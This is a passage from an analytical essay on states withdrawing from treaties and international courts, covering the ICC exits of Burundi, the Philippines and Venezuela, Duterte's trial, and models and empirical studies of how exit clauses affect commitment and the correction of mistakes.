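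The African judges allowed the kind of partial exit that the Inter-American Court had refused Peru, although states can also choose whether to accept the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. States that leave this way remain bound by the African human rights charter, and the African Commission or other states can still bring cases against them, but such cases are few. Tanzania, the African court's host, had been the defendant in more cases than any other country, so its withdrawal alone removed a large part of the court's work.

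### Crimes committed before the exit

A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for what it did as a member. The Inter-American Commission applied this rule to Trinidad in a case Helfer cites, keeping jurisdiction over everything the state had done before its exit took effect, including acts whose consequences appeared only later.

The rule matters most at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Under Article 127 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a withdrawal takes effect after one year and does not affect any "matter which was already under consideration by the Court". Burundi gave notice in October 2016, six months after the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination to decide whether to investigate. The judges authorized a full investigation in October 2017, just before the exit took effect. They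 held that Burundi had to cooperate and that the court could still prosecute crimes committed while Burundi was a member, no matter how long ago it left.

The Philippines was a harder case because the investigation came later. The prosecutor announced a preliminary examination of President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs" in February 2018, and the Philippines gave notice five weeks later. Its exit took effect in March 2019, but the judges did not authorize an investigation until September 2021. After his arrest in March 2025, Duterte argued that a court cannot open an investigation in a country that is no longer a member.

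The pre-trial judges unanimously rejected this in October 2025. According to Vera Files, they upheld jurisdiction over alleged crimes from November 2011 to 16 March 2019, the last day of membership. The Appeals Chamber agreed by a majority in April 2026. *A Not So Clean Break* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that the Chamber distinguished between having jurisdiction and exercising it. The court has jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state is a member. It can normally exercise that jurisdiction only while the state is still a member, but Article 127 makes an exception for matters already under consideration.

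The dispute was therefore about whether a preliminary examination counts as such a "matter". The defence said it did not, arguing that nothing in the statute governs preliminary examinations. The chamber replied that the statute gives the prosecutor legal duties even at that stage, and that examination and investigation are parts of one procedure. It added that a state should not be able to avoid the court by giving notice as soon as it learns of an examination. One judge said the result struck "an appropriate balance" between the right to leave and the duties accepted on joining (BusinessWorld, 2026).

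Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained that an investigation might now open "even twenty years down the line", according to GMA News. The chamber did require the examination to begin before the exit takes effect. But it rejected the argument that the prosecutor must finish it within the notice year, so Kaufman's concern about long delays afterwards is reasonable.

The trial opened on 30 November 2026. Duterte, 81, pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity, covering more than 80 alleged murders between 2013 and 2018. The defence denies any state-wide policy to kill. The judges are unlikely to give a verdict before 2028, according to AsiaOne's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians'* (2026).

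The trial required the ICC to keep jurisdiction after the Philippines withdrew, but it also required a government willing to let Duterte be arrested. Duterte is in The Hague because his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., fell out with the Duterte family and let the police arrest him. Burundi has had no similar political change, and nobody has stood trial at the ICC over the killings there. Ochoa describes continuing murders, disappearances and torture with almost total impunity.

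Leaving also shielded later conduct from the court. Duterte remained president for more than three years after the exit took effect, and the court has no jurisdiction over drug-war killings from that period.

Russia is the clearest example of a state that lost in court and ignored the result. On 15 March 2022, three weeks after invading Ukraine, it announced that it was leaving the Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council expelled it the next day, and the convention stopped binding Russia that September. More than 17,000 applications against Russia were then pending at the European Court of Human Rights. The court has continued to decide such cases, and in July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. But Russian law forbids officials to carry out judgments that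 became final after 15 March 2022.

Venezuela will test the ICC's rule again, having given notice of withdrawal on 24 July 2026, during an investigation of members of its armed forces and other officials announced in 2021. The investigation continues, as Ruiz points out in *Venezuela ICC Withdrawal Won't Halt Crimes Probe* (2026). Unlike the Philippines, Venezuela has little room to dispute this, because the investigation was open years before the notice. The foreign minister called the decision "irrevocable", according to Reuters' *Venezuela notifies UN of withdrawal from ICC, alleging ‘bias’* (2026). However, states can normally take back a notice until it takes effect, and Venezuela's takes effect in July 2027.

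The Duterte ruling makes it harder for a government to escape an examination that has already begun, but it may also encourage governments to leave earlier. A government that expects an examination now does best to leave before it opens, just as the wartime limits on leaving the landmine ban give governments a reason to leave before a war. The withdrawal would still not take effect for a year, and the prosecutor could open an examination during that time.

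### Parliaments, national courts and elections

International law does not regulate who within a state may decide to leave a treaty, so national courts sometimes settle the question. In June 2015 South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, fly home although the ICC wanted him for genocide. South African courts ruled that letting him leave was unlawful, and in October 2016 the government gave notice that it would leave the ICC.

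An opposition party and several campaign groups sued, and in February 2017 South Africa's High Court held the notice of withdrawal invalid. *Treaty Exit*, a supplement to a law textbook, quotes the judges as finding it "constitutionally untenable" for ministers to end a treaty alone, because parliament must approve a treaty before it binds the country. The British Supreme Court had used similar reasoning a month earlier in the Miller case on Brexit. South Africa's government revoked the notice in March.

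Other courts have been more reluctant to intervene. *Treaty Exit* also describes how American judges dismissed challenges to President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan and President Bush's departure from the ABM Treaty, without deciding whether Congress had to agree. The Philippine Supreme Court ruled on the country's ICC exit only in 2021, two years after it took effect, but added that the Philippines still had to accept the ICC's jurisdiction over its years as a member.

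A parliamentary vote is a weak safeguard if the government controls parliament. Peru's Congress approved Fujimori's rejection of the Inter-American Court, Burundi's parliament voted overwhelmingly to leave the ICC, and Venezuela's National Assembly also voted to leave the ICC in December 2025. Zuccari examined 179 African treaties and the constitutions of all 54 African states, and found that these tend to give parliaments power over withdrawal or recognize a right to revoke a withdrawal. He thinks such rules help keep treaty obligations stable, and they probably do in South Africa, but much less in Burundi.

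Governments elected during the notice period have reversed two exits. In one case, The Gambia gave notice in November 2016 that it would leave the ICC. Voters removed President Yahya Jammeh the next month, and his successor rescinded the notice.

Hungary announced in April 2025 that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC), as Prime Minister Viktor Orbán welcomed Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted over alleged crimes in Gaza. It gave formal notice in June. Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026, and in late May the new parliament cancelled the exit, days before it would have taken effect. With a six-month notice period, like that of the Open Skies Treaty, Hungary would have left before the election. Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026) urges the European Union to use the reversal to strengthen support for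 the court elsewhere.

### Whether governments leave to escape judgment

Withdrawal as a form of protest is fairly new. Zuccari finds that 19 of the 25 withdrawal notices the UN Secretary-General received between 1950 and 1970 concerned obsolete treaties. The table lists twelve exits from courts. Such exits are still too rare for detailed statistical analysis, but their timing gives some evidence about states' motives.

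| State | What it left | Notice | Case or inquiry at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago | American Convention | May 1998 | Petitions from prisoners on death row |
| Peru | Inter-American Court (attempted) | July 1999 | Retrial ordered six weeks earlier |
| Venezuela | American Convention | September 2012 | Judgment in June for a man jailed over two bombings |
| Rwanda | Petitions to African Court | February 2016 | Opposition leader's hearing days later |
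| Burundi | ICC | October 2016 | Preliminary examination opened in April |
| Philippines | ICC | March 2018 | Preliminary examination announced five weeks earlier |
| Tanzania | Petitions to African Court | November 2019 | Ruling on mandatory death sentences a week later |
| Benin | Petitions to African Court | March 2020 | Order in February halting a seizure of property |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Petitions to African Court | April 2020 | Order a week earlier to suspend a rival politician's arrest warrant |
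| Tunisia | Petitions to African Court | March 2025 | Petitions over jailed opposition politicians |
| Hungary | ICC (revoked) | June 2025 | Arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister |
| Venezuela | ICC | July 2026 | Investigation announced in 2021 |

Six of the twelve governments (Peru, Rwanda, the Philippines, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire) gave notice within two months before or after a court took a step this sensitive against them. If a court took such a step against a given government once every two years, and exits were unrelated to these steps, about one notice in six, or two of the twelve, would fall that close. The comparison is rough, since it is easy to find a relevant case once one knows the date of the exit. Tanzania should probably not count, because it faced rulings so often that almost any date would have been close to one.

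The timing shows that court cases prompt governments to leave, but not that leaders were protecting themselves. That motive is most plausible for Burundi, the Philippines, and Venezuela in 2026, where prosecutors were examining the conduct of people in or close to the government. The evidence is especially strong for Duterte, who ordered the Philippines' withdrawal and is now the defendant. Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, had been vice-president under Nicolás Maduro, whose government the ICC is investigating. In Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire, the cases helped political opponents, so the governments were defending their hold on power rather than keeping officials out of prison. South Africa and Hungary wanted to avoid arresting a foreign leader. Benin objected to a ruling in a private commercial dispute.

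Governments can also avoid accountability without leaving a court. Kenya's parliament voted twice to leave the ICC while the court was pursuing leading Kenyan politicians, but Kenya never gave notice of withdrawal. The prosecutor dropped the case against President Uhuru Kenyatta in 2014, complaining that the government had withheld evidence. In 2016 the judges ended the case against his deputy, William Ruto, in which several witnesses had changed their stories. States that obstruct a court while remaining members do not appear in the table, so a count of exits understates how often governments avoid accountability.

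### The case for leaving

The complaint that the ICC is biased was strongest in 2016, when nine of its ten investigations concerned Africa. The Security Council can also refer cases to the court from countries that never joined it. Three of the Council's five permanent members, the United States, Russia and China, are not members of the court, so they can expose others to a court whose authority they reject. Reforming the court alone cannot remove this inequality.

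But African governments had asked for five of those nine investigations, and the court has since issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu. Venezuela's version of the complaint is weaker. Its foreign minister accused the court of "geographical bias" against Latin America and Africa, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026). The Venezuelan investigation was the court's first in Latin America, and five Latin American governments had joined Canada in requesting it.

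In September 2025, the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger jointly announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court "with immediate effect" and called it a tool of neo-colonial repression. Under the Rome Statute, each state stays bound until a year after the UN Secretary-General receives its written notice, so the announcement itself did not release any of them.

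Zuccari regards such "collective withdrawal" as a reaction to "legal imperialism", meaning one state's use of law to extend its power into another. The term fits some of the military and tax agreements that African states inherited from the colonial period. It fits the ICC less well, because these states chose to join and Mali asked the court to investigate in 2012. The three governments had also left the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, in January 2025, so their citizens lost access to its court. They had announced that exit six weeks after the ECOWAS court ordered Niger to release its deposed president, although they mainly blamed the bloc's sanctions.

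Trinidad had a better argument. The American Convention permits the death penalty for the most serious crimes in countries that have not abolished it, and most Trinidadians supported the penalty. As Helfer notes, later interpretations of human rights treaties amounted to abolition in practice. Voters could reasonably object that judges had imposed a rule their country had never accepted. But Trinidad removed international protection from everyone to execute a few dozen people, and it hanged nine men in the month after the exit took effect.

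The debate in Britain is also about who should decide, chiefly on immigration. In June 2022 a judge in Strasbourg blocked the first flight taking asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda. The Conservative Party adopted withdrawal from the European Convention as its policy in October 2025, and Reform UK, its rival on the right, also wants to leave. Supporters of leaving argue that the court has stretched the right to family life to cover deportations the drafters never considered, and that Parliament cannot correct it. They add that Canada and Australia protect rights well without a supranational court. No British minister faces charges in Strasbourg, and the court rules against Britain only a few times a year, so the wish to escape accountability explains little of the support for leaving.

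Britain's withdrawal from the European Convention on Human Rights would take six months. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement commits Britain to giving the convention effect in Northern Ireland, and the EU could end the police and judicial cooperation in its trade agreement with Britain. People in Britain would lose the only international court that hears their human rights complaints. Britain would still be bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but it has never let individuals petition the covenant's Human Rights Committee.

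Britain's Labour government has tried to change how the European Convention on Human Rights is interpreted without leaving it. In December 2025 it joined 26 other members of the Council of Europe in calling for a narrower reading of the convention in migration cases. An earlier British effort had some success when a 2012 conference in Brighton led to an amendment, in force since 2021, that added a reference to national governments' discretion to the convention's preamble.

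## Whether a right to leave weakens commitment

A withdrawal clause might make members less reliable, or it might produce commitments that no state would otherwise offer. Burundi gave notice to the International Criminal Court after the prosecutor began examining its conduct, and Finland left the landmine ban when it began to fear it might need mines. In such cases, states seem to keep their commitments only while convenient. Departures alone can't show the clause's overall effect, because they leave out the treaties that states kept although they could have left, and those they would never have joined without a way out.

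### The case against a right to leave

The best-known argument that a right to leave weakens commitment comes from constitutional law. Sunstein (1991), in *Constitutionalism and Secession*, argued against giving a country's regions a constitutional right to secede, which the Soviet constitution granted and the American one does not. In a passage quoted by Leventoglu and colleagues, who disagree with it, he warned that such a right would make compromise harder, raise the stakes of everyday politics and create "dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation". Bordignon and Brusco (2001), in *Optimal secession rules*, built an economic model of a related concern. Combined and applied to treaties, the two arguments have four steps.

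Cooperation often benefits its members only if it lasts. A country that closes its vaccine factories because its neighbours have promised to supply it will regret the closures if they withdraw a year later. In Bordignon and Brusco's model, the members of a federation benefit directly from the belief that it will last.

One argument is that a right to leave makes departures more likely because it gives members a lawful procedure and spares them from having to ask permission. Omitting exit rules makes leaving harder, so Bordignon and Brusco treat the omission as a way for members to commit themselves to staying.

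Members will put less into a union or treaty if they expect others to leave. Helfer, who generally favours exit clauses, accepts that states that want to cooperate have less reason to spend money on complying with a treaty if they fear their partners will soon quit.

A member that can leave easily may never do so, but it can demand concessions for staying, and the others may have to grant them. Helfer describes how the United States and the European Communities did something similar in the 1990s. They withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the whole package of new obligations or lose the old treaty's protection in the two largest markets.

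The League of Nations is the usual example of the danger of a right to leave. Germany, Italy and Japan used their right to leave it in the decade before the Second World War, which Helfer thinks partly explains why the United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause. But Japan had already occupied Manchuria when it gave notice in 1933, so the clause did not cause that invasion.

A ban on withdrawal does less to deter members of a treaty than regions of a country. A federal government can use its courts, police and army against a region that tries to secede, but treaty members seldom have anything comparable to use against a member that leaves. Indonesia, for example, left the United Nations even though the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause.

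Bordignon and Brusco find that secession rules are best once a federation is breaking up, because they make the separation less damaging, but may be a mistake at the outset if they make a break-up more likely. The best constitution balances the two effects and "may avoid explicit secession rules". This conclusion is more qualified than the warning people take from their paper.

Silence about withdrawal also carries risks. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019) found that constitutions that are ambiguous about secession are associated with more violence but no greater chance of success for secessionists. Ambiguity lets a movement gather support without settling whether it may leave. Ginsburg and Versteeg recommend that drafters address the question directly, whether with a clear ban or a clear right.

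Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, explain why a clause's wording can matter even if nobody can enforce it. Their three-member game has two stable outcomes: a disadvantaged member leaves and the others let it go, or it stays because it expects them to punish it for leaving. Members learn from the clause which outcome to expect. If that is right, a clause that permits withdrawal weakens commitment partly because the remaining members take it to mean that they should not retaliate.

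A threat to leave can be self-defence rather than blackmail. A minority that cannot leave has to accept whatever the majority decides, so the majority has little reason to hold back. Leventoglu and colleagues argue that a right to leave that is easy to use can make a federation more stable. Huysmans explained Article 50 in a similar way, as protection for a member that has no veto. Whether a particular threat is extortion or self-defence depends on what the state is asking for, and a withdrawal clause cannot separate the two.

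### The case for one

Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. Governments sign treaties without knowing how their economies will fare, what their enemies will do or how a future court will rule. If they can leave easily when an agreement goes wrong, more of them will ratify it, and they will accept broader or more demanding obligations. In a 2001 passage that Helfer quotes, Barbara Koremenos and two colleagues similarly argued that flexibility lets states gain from cooperation without tying themselves to an arrangement that may become undesirable.

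Helfer also expects that if leaving is too hard and the obligations become unexpectedly burdensome, many members will break the rules while remaining in the treaty. If exit is available, states that would otherwise become habitual violators can leave.

Helfer points out that a strict withdrawal clause, or a ban on leaving, discourages states that are not serious about complying from joining. Huysmans cites economists who make the same point about contracts, where a party may give up its right to leave to show that it means to stay. A treaty with 40 reliable members may achieve more than one with 100 doubtful ones, particularly in arms control, where one state's cheating can endanger everyone.

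Much of the disagreement is about timing. Drafters want leaving to be easy before a treaty exists, so that states will join, and hard afterwards, so that members will stay, but they have to choose one clause for both purposes.

### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. In each period, a state gains 3 if everyone cooperates. It gains 5 if it cheats or has left while the others are still cooperating. Once they respond, everyone gets 1 per period. A gain is worth 0.9 times as much for each period it is delayed, so getting 1 in every period forever is worth 10 today, and staying in the treaty, with everyone cooperating, is worth 30.

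Suppose the state can cheat in secret for eight periods before the others find out and respond. Those eight periods at 5 are worth 28.5 today, and the periods at 1 that follow are worth 4.3. Cheating is worth 32.8 in all, so the state cheats.

Leaving openly on four periods' notice is less attractive. The state keeps cooperating during the notice period, which is worth 10.3, while the others prepare. If this preparation lets them respond only four periods after it leaves, the state gains 5 in each of those periods, worth 11.3 today, and 1 in every period after that, worth 4.3. The total is 25.9.

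This state would cheat rather than use its right to leave, so taking that right away would not stop it. Faster detection would stop it, because if the others responded within six periods, cheating would be worth at most 28.7, which is less than the state would get by staying. A notice period therefore deters only if the others also detect breaches quickly. Otherwise, a state that wants the gain will take it without giving notice.

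The other members also have to use the notice period to prepare their response. If they did nothing during the four periods of notice and still needed eight more to respond, leaving would be worth 31.8, which is more than staying, because the notice would only have delayed the state's gain. The Security Council took no action during most of North Korea's notice period.

The same numbers illustrate what worries Sunstein, Bordignon and Brusco. If a state sees a 5 percent chance in each period that its partner will leave and that both will then get 1, the value of staying falls from 30 to 23.8. Cheating now benefits the state unless the partner responds within four periods, down from six. The state has less to lose by cheating because the cooperation may end anyway. Fear of departures can thus weaken compliance even if nobody leaves.

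A right to leave can make a state more willing to join. Suppose that staying out is worth 10 to a state, and that it may find, as soon as it joins, that the treaty is bad and makes it lose 2 in every period. If the state could never leave, a bad treaty would be worth −20, and the state would join only if the risk of a bad treaty was 40 percent or less. If it could leave on four periods' notice, a bad treaty would be worth about −0.3, and the state would accept a risk of up to 66 percent.

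| Notice period | Value of a treaty that turns out badly | Highest risk at which the state joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Any |
| 4 periods | −0.3 | 66% |
| 8 periods | −7.1 | 54% |
| 12 periods | −11.5 | 48% |
| No right to leave | −20 | 40% |

A right to leave can also make a state more ambitious. Suppose a state would gain 4 a period from a deeper version of the treaty if it went well and lose 5 if it went badly, and that both versions have a 30 percent risk of failure. A state that can never leave prefers the original, which is worth 15 to it, against 13 for the deeper version. If it can leave on four periods' notice, it prefers the deeper version, which is then worth 24.8, against 20.9 for the original.

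Besides requiring notice, a treaty can make leaving harder by imposing a financial penalty, as Huysmans and Crombez mention. In the example, suppose a state can leave at once, the others need eight periods to respond, and the penalty is 3. Leaving a treaty that works is then worth 29.8, slightly less than staying. Leaving a bad one is worth 7, so the state would join even if the risk of the treaty turning out badly were as high as 87 percent. The penalty deters opportunism, and it discourages membership less than four periods' notice does. But it is difficult to collect, since Helfer observes that financial penalties are a credible threat in few treaties outside trade.

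The example is greatly simplified. Every state has the same payoffs, cooperation never resumes after a breach, and leaving does not damage a state's reputation.

### How drafters respond to the risk

Governments behave as if they believed both arguments. Koremenos and Nau studied the 86 agreements in their random sample that had a withdrawal clause. They found that notice periods tended to be longer in agreements that deal with what they call an enforcement problem, where each state gains by breaking the rules while the others keep them. Minimum stays tended to be longer in agreements that deal with a commitment problem, where a government may later be tempted to go back on its own promise.

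Drafters also vary how long a treaty binds a state depending on its partner. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, which protect one country's investors in the other. They calculated how long each treaty would bind a state that gave notice the day after ratifying it. Some treaties allow notice only during a fixed window and renew automatically if a government misses it.

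A democracy whose companies invest abroad wants to bind the host government, but the same terms bind the democracy too, and its voters may later want new environmental or health rules. Huikuri and Shim found that democratic investor countries obtained longer commitments from less democratic hosts, but they found no such pattern when the investor country was an autocracy. Their interviews with treaty negotiators supported this explanation.

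These studies show that governments expect easy exit to be risky with some partners and on some subjects, but not that stricter clauses work. Wu (2024), a study of 473 investment treaties involving 112 countries over 50 years, gives reason to doubt that they do. Many of these treaties have a sunset clause, which continues to protect existing investments after the treaty ends. Drafters meant these clauses to bind the host country. Wu found that countries with better scores on international performance rankings were more likely to terminate a treaty unilaterally when its sunset clause was longer. One possible reason is that investors who remain protected have less cause to flee, so the government risks less by leaving.

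### Whether exit rights bring in more members

The most direct test of the claim about membership comes from environmental treaties, where every country benefits from clean air or healthy fish stocks whether or not it has joined. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) coded the notice periods of 619 such treaties in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. They modelled which states signed which treaties between 2004 and 2014, controlling for each treaty's popularity, subject and strictness of obligations.

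A treaty that required more than twelve months' notice had about ten times the odds of attracting another signature as one that required exactly twelve. Treaties with shorter notice did worse than the twelve-month ones, and so did those that specified no notice period, which may have allowed no withdrawal at all. This suggests that states want to be able to leave but also want some protection against others leaving suddenly. My table of joining risks covers only the first preference.

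The result for long notice is fragile. Only about 2 percent of the treaties, or roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months' notice. When Peacock and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1994 to 2004, long notice was associated with fewer signatures rather than more. They conclude that the effect changed over time, but with so few treaties, the reversal could easily reflect a handful of unusual cases.

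Their other finding suggests that governments may not carefully weigh these clauses or the risk of being trapped in a treaty. A state was more likely to sign a treaty if it had already signed others with the same notice period, and having signed four rather than one roughly doubled the odds. Peacock and colleagues attribute this to officials who prefer familiar wording and like to confirm their own earlier decisions.

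Less evidence exists on whether exit rights lead states to make deeper commitments. Huikuri and Shim cite research that found that deeper agreements tend to be more flexible, but that research mainly concerns trade agreements and clauses that let a member temporarily suspend an obligation. A government might well accept lower tariffs because it can raise them again in an emergency, and still not care much whether it can leave the agreement.

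### What happens to a state that leaves

If leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with others, states have a reason to stay even when they have a right to leave, and a withdrawal clause weakens commitment less than it seems to. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) tested whether leaving does such damage, using United Nations records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. He studied 222 cases in which a single state was the first to leave a treaty and the others remained bound. He excluded later departures from the same treaty because one exit can prompt others, and states that expected them might have changed their behaviour in advance.

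For each case, Schmidt compared the remaining members with states that had never belonged to the treaty but had traded with the departing state and joined treaties with it at similar rates during the previous four years. He then counted how often each group ratified other treaties that the departing state already belonged to. If the members' rate fell relative to the outsiders' after the exit, the exit was a likely cause.

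After a withdrawal, the treaty's members made 7.9 percent fewer of the ratifications studied, on average over seven years. A typical treaty in the study had about 25 members, which together would have been expected to make 368 such ratifications in that time but made about 29 fewer. Outsiders hardly changed their behaviour, although they could learn of the withdrawal just as easily. Schmidt infers that states react more to a broken relationship than to news that another state is unreliable.

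Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Exits from environmental and human rights treaties reduced it less, perhaps because they did less direct harm to the other governments. Only nine of the 222 cases concerned security, however, so the finding about direct harm rests mostly on economic treaties.

Schmidt therefore studied one security case closely. In 1966 France withdrew from the agreement governing allied troops in NATO countries, though it remained in the alliance. President Charles de Gaulle had announced his intentions long before, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations, but they were still angry. When de Gaulle said that American troops must leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included those buried in military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials pressed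 for harsher terms in the talks that followed, even at some risk to military cooperation.

NATO members joined fewer treaties with France after 1966, relative to other countries, but the rate had returned to its old level by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. They seem to have blamed de Gaulle more than France. Schmidt warns that the case may be unusual, since a change of leader made little difference in the wider data.

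A drop of 7.9 percent is modest. It might make a government hesitate to quit a fisheries agreement, but it would hardly stop one that believed its survival was in danger. The average probably understates the effect of important exits, because many of the 222 cases had little political significance, and the drop was larger when a major power left or the treaty had many members.

The study also compares leaving with staying, although the alternative to leaving a bad treaty may be to cheat on it. United Nations records do not show which states quietly stopped complying, so Schmidt could not test whether other states forgive an open exit more readily than a breach. Helfer expects they usually do, though he thinks abandoning a major organization may harm a state's reputation more than breaking a single rule.

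Frequent withdrawal also does not mark a state as a bad partner. According to *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation that identified more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, the states most prone to leaving treaties, even relative to the number they have joined, are often those most invested in cooperation, such as Canada and Sweden. Many of their exits may be from obsolete treaties, since governments that take treaties seriously are also careful to leave outdated ones properly.

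### What happens to those left behind

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied withdrawals from 532 international organizations, starting in 1909, and found that withdrawals generally did not lead to an organization's death. If they regularly did, the case against a right to leave would be much stronger. A founding member's departure could hasten an organization's death, but when an economically powerful state left, the organization seemed more likely to survive, often because it reformed or the state came back.

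That last result is surprising, since a rich member takes its money with it. The likely explanation is that the remaining members try harder to save an organization when they have more to lose. Powerful states may also tend to quit organizations that can survive without them, in which case the exit itself did not help the organization survive. An earlier version of the research, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that a single exit could be inconsequential but that several raised the organization's risk of death.

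An organization's survival is weak evidence of commitment, because it can keep its offices and staff for decades after its members have stopped relying on it. Sunstein was concerned with the quality of cooperation as much as its duration. In a second study, which bears more closely on quality, Schmidt found that withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty the state has left but hinders reform of other treaties. The remaining members repair the damaged treaty to keep cooperating, while their worsened relations with the departing state slow negotiations elsewhere.

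Public opinion also seems fairly resistant to the effects of withdrawal. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, reports that support for international cooperation largely holds up around the world when the United States pulls out of an agreement, and that the announcement mainly influences Republicans. She considers a cascade of withdrawals unlikely, but the departures from the landmine treaty show that one can still happen among neighbours who fear the same enemy.

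### Why the effect of the clause remains unproved

None of these studies isolates the effect of having a right to leave. Koremenos and Nau found that drafters choose stricter clauses where they expect trouble, and so did Huikuri and Shim. Suppose a strict clause cuts the share of members that cheat in a risky field from 30 to 20 percent, while 10 percent cheat under a loose clause in a safe field. A simple comparison would show twice as much cheating under the strict clause, even though that clause had reduced cheating.

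States also choose which treaties to join. If members of treaties that don't allow withdrawal comply unusually well, this may be because states with doubts stayed out. Statistical controls can account for wealth, trade or type of government, but not for how sincerely a government meant to comply when it signed.

The evidence on departures has a similar gap. Schmidt checked whether cooperation had declined before each exit and generally found that it had not, so earlier quarrels probably don't explain his results. But his method cannot rule out that a new government left the treaty and offended its partners in other ways at the same time. Since he studied only states that left, his results also cannot show how many others stayed because they feared the consequences.

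A better test would follow one organization before and after it gained a withdrawal clause, but there are few examples. UNESCO lost members both before and after it adopted its clause. Only Britain has given notice to leave the European Union under Article 50, and it did so more than seven years after the article came into force. In the years between, the Union went through a debt crisis and a dispute over refugees, either of which could have affected members' willingness to stay far more than a little-known procedure.

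## Whether a right to leave keeps mistakes correctable

A state loses much less from joining a bad treaty if it can leave, as the commitment model showed. But its exit may do nothing for the states that remain, and may turn out to be a mistake.

An arrangement is correctable if people can notice that it is mistaken and change or end it without too much harm or difficulty. People who defend withdrawal clauses on this ground often fail to distinguish between letting one member escape a bad arrangement, improving the arrangement itself, and reversing an exit and its effects.

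Greenland left the European Community's fishing regime in 1985, but the rules stayed the same for the remaining members. In 2009 the European Commission estimated that fleets were still overfishing 88 percent of the Community's stocks. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. A later president who regretted withdrawing would have had no treaty to rejoin, and a new treaty would not have removed the weapons Russia had developed in the meantime.

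The argument that leaving corrects mistakes has three premises. Governments learn from experience which treaties are bad, circumstances change in ways the drafters could not foresee, and the threat of departure makes other members listen.

### Whether governments leave the right treaties

Governments learn, but they still misjudge some treaties. Suppose one in five of a state's treaties is a mistake, and its government judges treaties correctly 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 treaties, it recognizes 16 of the 20 bad ones but wrongly judges 16 of the 80 sound ones to be bad. If it leaves every treaty it thinks is bad, half of its 32 exits are errors.

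If the state leaves only when a second government, elected during the notice period, independently agrees, it leaves about 13 bad treaties and 3 sound ones, so four exits in five are from bad treaties. But it also stays in seven bad treaties instead of four. Real governments don't judge independently, but elections in the Gambia and Hungary did reverse two exits from the International Criminal Court.

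The example is also relevant only if governments leave treaties because they think the treaties are bad for their countries. Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor began examining his own conduct, so that withdrawal is not evidence that the country had learned that joining was a mistake.

Circumstances do change, as the argument assumes, but withdrawal is often a clumsy response. Some changes affect every member, as when the 1935 convention on women's underground work became obsolete. States left it one by one, although its members could have ended it for everyone much earlier. Other changes are temporary. Finland left the landmine convention because of the threat from Russia, and it will stay out after the threat recedes unless a future government decides to rejoin.

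### Whether a threat to leave makes others listen

*Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (Slapin, 2007) models when such threats work. A reluctant state and a keen one are deciding how closely to integrate, on a scale from 0, the present position, to 1. The keen state makes the proposals. Slapin uses algebra, but numbers make the logic easier to follow.

Suppose the reluctant state prefers a policy of 0.2 and the keen one prefers 0.8, and each state's loss is the distance between its preferred policy and the outcome. If the reluctant state has a veto, the most it will accept is 0.4, which is as far from 0.2 as 0 is. Without a guaranteed veto, it can only threaten to leave. If it leaves, each state follows its own policy, but both lose something from the separation.

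The keen state demands 0.8, which would make the reluctant state lose 0.6. If the reluctant state would lose only 0.4 by leaving, its threat to leave is credible. The keen state would lose 0.4 by settling for the compromise, so it gives way only if it would lose more than that from the departure. If it would lose 0.3, it lets the reluctant state leave. If the reluctant state would lose 0.7 by leaving, its threat is not credible and the keen state gets everything it wants.

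In that last case, the reluctant state would be better off with a veto in a union that nobody could leave. The possibility of exit hurts it because the keen state can tell it to accept the terms or leave. The published version, *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (Slapin 2009), treats this threat of exclusion as a source of power in its own right.

Slapin takes his examples from British history. Harold Wilson threatened to leave the Community in 1974 and, after months of talks, declared that he had won significant concessions. Margaret Thatcher threatened to block Community business instead, and in 1984 the other members gave Britain a two-thirds rebate on its budget contribution. But when France and Germany threatened to go ahead with the Single European Act without Britain, Thatcher accepted more majority voting. Slapin suggests that the other members conceded the rebate because they expected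 to want a veto themselves, Germany over monetary union and France over farm subsidies. They had reason to think so, but Slapin offers no direct evidence that they did.

The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that exit clauses strengthen weak states by making their threats to leave more credible. In Slapin's terms, this is half of what a weak state needs, because a clause can make leaving less damaging for that state but does not increase the damage to the other members, which may be slight.

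Even a successful threat to leave may correct very little, because a state usually asks for what it needs to stay, which may be an exception for itself. The rebate reduced Britain's payments, but it made other members pay more and left the Community's farm spending, the main cause of the imbalance, largely in place. David Cameron's renegotiation of February 2016 was similar. With a referendum approaching, he obtained an exemption for Britain from "ever closer union" and a way to limit welfare payments to newly arrived European workers.

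### Weiler on closing the exit

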